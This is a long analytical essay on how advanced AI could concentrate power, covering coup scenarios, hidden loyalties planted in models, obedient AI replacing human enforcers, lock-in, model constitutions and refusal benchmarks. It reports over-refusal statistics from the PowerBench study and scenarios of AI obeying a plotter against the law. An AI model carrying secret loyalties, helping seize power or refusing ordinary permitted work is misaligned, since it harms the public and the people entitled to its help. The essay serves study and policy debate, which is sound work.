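In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could hardly have warned other physicists without spreading the secret. Closing the physics departments would have made thousands of physicists wonder why, and pieces of glass would have remained everywhere even if a government had banned it. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

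Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and the world can't reliably stop states from endangering one another. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

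Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a bomb that was easy to make, regardless of the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would still succeed, and each might destroy a city.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it flags and can send a drone or a police unit. Such a system would take years to build, while the danger might appear with only days' warning, so Bostrom discusses building it early and leaving it mostly unused. Any country that refused to take part would put all the others at risk, so the world would also need some way to overrule it. Bostrom doesn't judge whether these measures would do more good than harm. He warns that a world government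 captured by a pernicious ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

Critics doubt that the danger is so great. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that not many people want a global catastrophe, and the economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass death and had money and trained scientists. Its attempts at biological attacks apparently hurt nobody, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people. This supports the critics' view of the past, but AI could supply the skill that the sect lacked. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want such a catastrophe would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would need thousands of them or just one.

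Bostrom's figures do give a reason to restrict access. If only 20,000 people can use a dangerous model, the expected number of would-be destroyers among them, at one in a million, is 0.02, even without vetting. But this number is the same whether the 20,000 work for one government project or for five licensed companies with 4,000 staff each. One of Bostrom's milder proposals resembles the five-company arrangement. Governments could have a small number of closely monitored providers make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it.

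### Treating chips like uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply the logic of nuclear weapons to AI. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and to protect the weights of the most capable models from theft.

Yet they oppose a single American crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. They expect that China would see it as a bid for permanent dominance and sabotage it, by hacking or even by attacking data centres, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and hope it would deter both sides. Deterrence could work only if each government could see what the other was doing and knew roughly which steps would provoke sabotage. This is harder than recognising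 a missile launch, because a company automates its own research gradually and indoors.

Others want a single project. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Its main concern was beating China. For safety reasons, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a *Multinational AGI Consortium* in 2023, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

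### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if Western countries merged their AGI efforts. Western companies would no longer race one another, although regulation could also slow them down. China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up, which could worsen the more dangerous race, between China and the West.

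Central control could also either reduce or increase the risk of theft. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 2% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. A single project with the same 2% risk would be much safer, but it would also be a more valuable target than any one of the companies. If stronger attacks raised its risk to 10%, it would be no safer than the five companies together.

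The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no Western competitors with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial reason to sell its best models to anyone. It would also work more closely with the government. Forethought worries that insiders could more easily give the project's models secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve a particular person. Rules could require the project to sell access and accept oversight, but its leaders could abandon a rule more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project may come to determine what happens next for the whole world. Others would then regain power only if the project chose to give it back.

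Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably be bad overall, though it warns against confidence on either side. This guess depends partly on its estimate that AI has a less than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals. Someone who puts that risk at 50% might accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for a slower race. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay mostly about the dangers of a single project, concedes that high safety standards may be harder to agree on when there are many developers.

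Forethought also thinks that how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several. For example, one organisation could do all the pre-training and safety testing and nothing else. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers.

### Building better shields

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the premise that defences can't keep up. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc: speeding up technologies that make defence easier, preferably ones that need no central operator. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would slow airborne pandemics, whether natural or deliberate. Software with a mathematical proof of its security would give hackers less to attack.

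Bostrom supports a similar principle, that protective technologies should arrive before the dangerous ones they protect against. He points out that even a technological determinist can accept this, since people may be able to change the order of inventions even if they can't prevent any of them. But he also thinks some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, will never have an adequate defence. Defences also take time to install. Putting good air filters in every school might take a decade, and a landlord who doesn't want to pay for them will do so only if a law requires it. But a city council could pass that law, so defence may need authority without concentrating much of it in one place.

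One argument for open-weight models is that they help with defence. Independent researchers can examine them for hidden loyalties, and a hospital can use one to find its own security flaws without asking a company's permission. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that we should judge such a model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines and other tools. This is a fair test, and many released models pass it. It is less reassuring for a model that could guide a beginner through making a virus, because the developer would learn of the mistake only after thousands of people had downloaded a copy. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, so restricting only closed models wouldn't delay such a release for long.

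Buterin has also described a way to limit AI without a single controller. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that if the danger became serious enough, large AI chips could require new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. If any of the three refused to sign, all the chips would stop. The same signatures would work for every chip, so no body could shut down its enemies' chips while leaving its friends' running. Someone would have to persuade every chipmaker to adopt the scheme, and chip owners might find ways around it.

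### Reactors and airliners

Winner thought a state with an atom bomb must keep it under a rigid chain of command, but no single authority has ever controlled the world's nuclear materials. In 1946 the American diplomat Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Countries instead ran their own reactors and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count the fuel.

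International control of nuclear weapons has worked better than many people expected. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is believed to have had one. Control has also failed badly at times. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Uranium inspectors have a great advantage over chip inspectors because physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas better software reduces the number of chips a dangerous model needs. If such a model needs 10,000 chips today and the number falls fourfold each year, it will need about 160 in three years. Inspectors could easily find a cluster of 10,000 chips but would probably miss many of the smaller ones. Counting chips may therefore protect people for only a few years, and defences would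 have to improve in that time.

Aviation is safe with many manufacturers, airlines and regulators. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The American regulator, which had let Boeing do much of the safety certification itself, was slow to act. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, European regulators followed a day later, and the United States did the same the day after that. If the American regulator had been the only one, the planes would have flown for longer. But people made aviation safe by learning from crashes, and they may not get the chance to learn from many disasters if bombs become as easy to make as Bostrom imagines.

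### Who would enforce the 2026 proposals?

At the start of 2026, American companies faced few binding limits on how they developed AI, but by December several of their leaders were asking for such limits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and some control over the pace of the whole field. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reported that he suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, and giving government the power to block training or releases.

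David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. There are grounds for suspicion. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. Anthropic could also easily afford a $20 million safety audit, which could put a start-up out of business. But a law that covered only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would exempt small start-ups from audits.

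Anthropic could also benefit from rules that are too weak. Its confidential draft bill from October would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

The proposals differ most in how many people could enforce them. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable in court even if they had followed the federal rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A Senate draft from September would also let Washington block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under the Senate draft, fewer other officials could act against a company that the president wanted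 to protect.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The ban would give the new department a great deal of power over companies, but the department would not have a superintelligent system of its own to misuse. In that respect, the ban would concentrate less power than a single state project.

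Two other efforts rely on agreement. In September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A compact could bring in countries that would never accept an American regulator, but without inspectors it would depend on governments to keep their word.

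### The cryptography request

The US government already restrains AI companies more than the public knew. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted a small team to do any further research in coordination with the agency.

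OpenAI and Anthropic said on 5 December that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings but announced no pause.

These events support part of the argument for control. Banks and hospitals need time to replace their old encryption, so secrecy is useful until they have done so, and publishing an attack before then would be reckless. But researchers at the two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others will too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser drew a similar conclusion in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), arguing for careful disclosure and against slowing research.

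A single guardian can also have its own reasons for leaving everyone else exposed, and its secrets can leak. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in 2017, and within weeks others had used it in an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

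VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. Even if the companies agreed with every decision, as they may well have, courts can't review orders they don't know about, and voters can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had displeased the president. The government could keep the mathematics secret but publish its rules for blocking models, and judges could hear the sensitive cases in private.

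### How many people should be able to say no?

Suppose three bodies examine every new model, any of them can block it, and each misses a real danger 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same danger only 0.1% of the time. False alarms will be more common, however. If each body also objects to 10% of safe models, about 27% of safe models will be blocked. The three bodies are likely to make the same mistakes if they all rely on one company's test results, so each needs its own staff and access to the models. Meeting that requirement is currently a serious obstacle in the United States, where VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency able to test the top models properly.

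The same arrangement restrains the people in charge. If using a dangerous model also required all three bodies to agree, a president who wanted to use it against political opponents would have to persuade the other two.

Safety therefore needs binding limits, and for the worst capabilities it may need very few users, but several bodies could enforce both. Enforcement would be much harder if dangerous AI could run on an ordinary laptop and no defence worked against it. Somebody would then have to monitor what people did at home in every country, and Bostrom's case for a global authority would be at its strongest. Even that authority could consist of national police forces under international inspection, as with nuclear fuel, and would not have to own the most powerful AI.

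Speed is a better reason for letting one person decide, because three committees may take weeks to respond to a model that is already doing damage. A law could let one official shut down a data centre immediately, but make the order expire after a few days unless a court renewed it.

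## Could a small group seize power through AI, and which steps depend on choices?

The expiry of an emergency order restrains an official only if the police and soldiers then stop enforcing it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar conclude that if AI did the enforcing, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power, including in an established democracy.

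They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when they wrote, but they thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. The weaknesses in encryption that AI companies found in 2026 suggest that AI may become dangerous at hacking well before robots can replace soldiers.

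### How AI could replace a plotter's allies

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought. A few battalions have sometimes been enough because the rest of the army stayed out. Mature democracies have hardly any coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation matters as well, since a colonel who would join a successful coup may still report the plotters if the coup looks likely to fail.

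A leader with an obedient AI workforce would not have to win over the colonel. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be this obedient by default, because there will be pressure to make systems in government and the armed forces follow the law. But AI could become this obedient without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's hypothetical examples, a government buys robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict. In another, a company lets its AI engineers carry out any legal instruction, because managers argue that stricter ethical rules would slow the work.

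Hidden loyalties are another risk, and Forethought wants independent auditors to check AI systems for them.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. A chief executive could demand unrestricted use of such a model to get more work done, and a president could demand it for national security. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer employees need access to the best model, and fewer people know what it can do. Forethought describes a head of state who, without needing any robots, uses a private AI adviser to win elections, find gaps in the constitution and weaken each check on executive power in turn.

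How long such an advantage lasts depends on whether feedback in AI research lets the leader pull away. If rivals catch up within three months, a plotter may have enough time for a coup but little time to dismantle a constitution.

Forethought bases its case on the history of coups and on reasoning about what AI could do, since nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind. The reasoning is strongest on why human reluctance matters. It is weakest on how quickly armies would replace people, because generals who don't trust robots to tell soldiers from civilians will not use them to secure the capital.

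### Losing power without a coup

Besides coups, Hadshar's profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours describes how a company or country might use AI to grow so rich that existing governments could no longer refuse it anything. People might also lose the ability to see what was happening, for example because they relied on AI advisers that subtly favoured the companies that made them. Each of these three developments could make the others easier. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future America in which elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the most generous benefits wins. Voters are getting richer and don't mind. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe.

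In that story, a judge could never point to a moment when someone seized power. Rules on lobbying, ownership and the neutrality of AI advisers might help, but a ban on coups would not. Conversely, a successful coup in one country would not be what Hadshar calls extreme power concentration, because no government today makes all the important decisions in the world.

The profile also gives reasons to expect power to stay distributed. Voters, journalists and most powerful people would lose out if a small group took over, so they have good reason to resist. Plotters might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them. That hesitation would weaken as alignment improved, because reliably obedient AI would be safer for plotters too. Remedies can also backfire. Giving officials more control over AI companies, for example, makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power but easier for the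 officials to do so.

### Six steps and what decides them

The coup scenarios vary a good deal, but most of them need the same six things to happen.

| Step | Mainly set by | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to do the work of seizing and holding power | Technology and competition | Nature limits what is possible, while rivalry affects how soon developers get there |
| A few people control the best AI | Competition and law | High costs leave few developers, but a law could make them share access |
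| The AI obeys those people | Design | Developers choose which instructions a model follows and which it refuses |
| Someone puts it in government or the armed forces | Competition and law | Rival armies create pressure to automate, but legislatures pay for the systems and can set conditions |
| Nobody stops the group | Law, and earlier choices about automation | Courts and officials need some means of resisting that the group does not control |
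| The result lasts | Technology and competition | AI could preserve a regime's rules, but foreign rivals could still bring it down |

The obedience step most clearly depends on a choice. A model that acts on instructions has to give some instructions priority over others, so developers have to decide whom it should obey. But nothing about chips or neural networks requires them to choose "the president" rather than "the president, within the law".

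Competition has more influence over deployment. An army that refused all automation might lose to one that didn't. But competition would make a coup more likely only if safeguards also put an army at a disadvantage. Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could need approval from several senior officials, and judges might have a veto. These checks would seriously handicap a missile defence system that has seconds to react, but a foreign enemy would gain little if an order for robots to surround the parliament took an hour longer. A country could therefore require more approvals for using military AI at home than for defending its border, and remain about as strong as its rivals.

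Forethought also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that one flaw could not give an attacker control of everything. It wants companies to share their strongest capabilities with auditors and the legislature when they can't safely share them with the public. A legislature with AI as good as the president's could check a claim that an emergency required new powers.

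A determined leader might remove these safeguards on the way to power. Forethought replies that some can't be removed without another party's consent, and that many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power would never work to create one. It adds that powerful people have a reason to support limits while they don't know which of them will be in a position to seize power. This last argument no longer applies once leaders can see who is ahead.

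### Putting numbers on the steps

Suppose the necessary AI already exists. Invented chances for the next four steps might look like this:

| Step, if all the earlier ones have happened | Chance |
|---|---|
| A few people control the AI | 0.8 |
| It obeys them even against the law | 0.5 |
| Someone gives it enough power in government or the armed forces | 0.4 |
| Nobody stops the group | 0.5 |

The chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8%. If a law on military AI halves the third figure to 0.2, the total falls to 4%, even though the technology is unchanged and every step is still possible.

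The real reduction could be smaller. A president who deploys the AI despite such a law has probably already outmanoeuvred the legislature, so the chance that nobody stops this president may be 0.7 rather than 0.5, which would make the total 5.6%. These figures also describe only one route, and a country that blocked it completely might still be vulnerable to another.

The figures can be multiplied because each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Multiplying unconditional chances can give a badly wrong answer when one cause makes several steps more likely. A war scare, for example, could persuade developers to put the president's orders first, hurry the army into deployment and make judges reluctant to interfere.

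Suppose the chance of a severe crisis is 20%. In a crisis, each of those three steps has a chance of 0.9, and otherwise each has a chance of 0.1. The overall chance of each step is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Someone who multiplied 0.26 by itself three times would get 1.8%. But the three steps tend to happen together, so the true figure is

0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.147,

or about 15%, which is eight times as high. The conditional chances give the right answer because they rise along the way, from 0.26 for the first step to about 0.65 for the second and 0.86 for the third.

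A long list of steps can therefore make a disaster look much less likely than it is. But when the steps share a cause, people can make all of them less likely by acting on that cause. Halving the chance of the crisis in this example reduces the total probability to about 7%. A rule that emergency purchases of military AI must meet the ordinary legal standards could also make all three steps less likely.

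### Whom should a model obey?

Two leading developers train their models using long published documents that describe how the models should behave. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. This is an attempt to restore the check that is lost when machines replace people who might have refused.

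The constitution relies mostly on the model's judgement. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that fixed rules make behaviour more predictable but can go wrong in unforeseen situations, so the company keeps them for a few especially dangerous behaviours. Judging whether power is legitimate is much harder after a disputed election, when two people claim to be president and each has a court ruling, than when a general arrests the parliament. If the model picks one claimant, it has helped to choose the president, but if it helps neither, the country may be left without working ministries.

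*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* argues that it is extremely unclear how Claude is expected to behave when the people giving it orders have no right to. When Claude disagrees with Anthropic, the most it may do is object and decline to take part. The essay finds no such limit when Claude has strong reason to believe that a mercenary group has stolen its weights. Anthropic wants Claude to put appropriate human oversight before its own ethical views for now, because the company may have given it mistaken values without noticing. A model that sabotaged orders it considered illegitimate would be dangerous if its judgement were bad. But this caution also means that Claude can refuse to help with a coup but can do little to stop one that other systems are carrying out.

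OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. The new version is organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build on its models direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. Earlier that year, OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it did not want control of AI concentrated in the hands of a few.

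This order of authority would stop a user from overriding OpenAI's limits, but it does little to restrain OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An order from a lawfully elected president who is slowly exceeding the law would be a very difficult case.

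The companies can also rewrite these documents at any time. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early for Anthropic to make its constitution hard to amend, since the document is an early draft and circumstances will change quickly. This is sensible because the text surely contains mistakes, but it gives Anthropic's executives partial control over a protection against them. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that a political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and that Anthropic's does not set out to do this. Anthropic's constitution also applies only to general-access models, so a version built for a government could follow different rules.

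### What models refuse today

Models may not behave as these documents intend. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help gaining or removing power. It also included 192 control requests, such as requests for dark fiction, that would not shift anyone's power but that a cautious assistant might still decline.

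| What the user wants | Average refusal |
|---|---|
| To gain power that nobody else loses | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Something that shifts no power (control) | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs more often than the other two kinds of power request, and those two also ranked in the same order for every model. In one of the power grabs, a new graduate wants a job setting the terms of use for a large scholarly archive. Thousands of contributors currently vote on those terms, but the board is about to replace the vote with a single official.

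Models refused 23.6% of requests involving power, but they refused control requests, which had nothing to do with power, almost as often. The effect of scale is better evidence that they respond to power itself. They refused 13.8% of power grabs against an individual and 41.3% of those against a whole society, while refusals of the control requests showed no such trend. They also refused power requests set in government more often than those in the average setting.

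The models still gave some help with nearly three-fifths of the power grabs against a society. The requests Martorell and colleagues wrote named no method and involved nothing illegal, which makes this result less alarming. Everyone who runs for office wants power that somebody else holds, and a model that refused to help any of them would mostly protect the people already in charge. Because the requests were legal and unspecific, the test can't show whether the models would help with a coup.

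The study has other limits. Each model gave one answer to one message, so the results don't show what a persistent user could get. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which seemed to lower refusals in a preliminary check of eight models. A single AI judge graded every answer. It agreed with the majority of human graders on 88% of a sample of 60, about as well as the graders agreed with one another.

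The average refusal rate may matter less for coups, because a plotter who can choose between suppliers needs only one model that is both capable and willing. The most compliant model refused 1.0% of power requests, and the strictest refused 35.1%. Forethought notes that some employees already use versions with few safeguards, so a plotter inside a company may not have to search for one.

Martorell and colleagues also found that the odds of a model refusing to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, meaning a system acting on its own account. This could slow an AI workforce that needs help from other companies' models. However, the difference was smaller when the target was a whole society, and an agent can claim to be human.

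Refusals by AI models work best when a single request reveals the user's purpose. A request for help with lobbying or finding security flaws may not, because lobbying is legal and the user may want to fix the flaws. Forethought therefore recommends that companies record how people use their models and review the records for patterns across many sessions. These records would also be a powerful surveillance tool, so it matters a great deal who can read them.

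### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A developer's limits matter less if a government can punish the developer for insisting on them. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

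Two courts have reached different results on the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

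The dispute weakens one of the safeguards that Forethought proposes. A government can't change a signed contract on its own, but it can choose which companies to sign with, and the appeals ruling lets it put a costly label on a company that refuses its terms. If just one supplier accepts fewer restrictions, the government can still get its weapons or surveillance, and Anthropic's refusal determines only whose model it uses.

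The majority's concern is still reasonable. A company that can change how an army's AI behaves has some power over the army, and nobody elected its executives. If they could disable weapons with a software update, they would hold some of the power that worries Forethought, even if their intentions were good. An officer would also want to know before a battle what the model will refuse to do.

Congress could settle the question better than either side. A law against using AI for mass surveillance of Americans would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied its AI, and voters could replace the people who wrote it. Neither ruling prevents Congress from passing such a law. Until it does, the limits on military AI depend largely on a bargain between officials and a few companies, and the officials have the stronger position because they can switch suppliers.

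### Would the result last?

Most people who have seized power have eventually lost it. Stead and Hobbs count a seizure of power as extreme only if AI helps a small group gain power, the group severely disempowers most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They explain that AI could protect rulers from foreign rivals and preserve their values after they die, as well as reduce their dependence on other people. They add that a society might come to depend on AI so completely that switching off the systems that kept the rulers in place would do it too much harm.

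In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi say they think "lock-in", a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. AI could cause lock-in by enforcing a constitution indefinitely. Human officials change their minds and retire, but an AI system can store exact copies of itself in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals have not drifted.

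A ruler could take power first and get this technology later. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who can hold power for only ten years, uses that time to secure twenty more, and gets the necessary AI before those twenty end. If a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, its chance of surviving ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and its chance of surviving fifty is about 8%. If AI arrives after ten years and cuts the yearly risk to 0.5%, a regime that has lasted that long has a 78% chance of surviving another fifty. People's choices in the first decade could therefore matter more than anything they do later.

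The argument is stronger for the survival of a set of rules than for the survival of a regime. Perfect copies of a constitution also preserve its mistakes, and a system that can't change may fail when the world changes. But allowing it to change might let it drift from what its founder wanted. Permanent rule would also probably require the country to be stronger than its rivals, or the rivals to prefer leaving it alone, because a dictator's AI could not otherwise keep foreign armies out.

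MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major international laws should lapse unless governments renew them. A country could apply the same rule to the authority of its military and police AI, so that the systems could keep operating inside the country only if the legislature voted to renew that authority every year or two. The legislature would have to adopt the rule and have engineers build it into the systems while it could still refuse to fund them.
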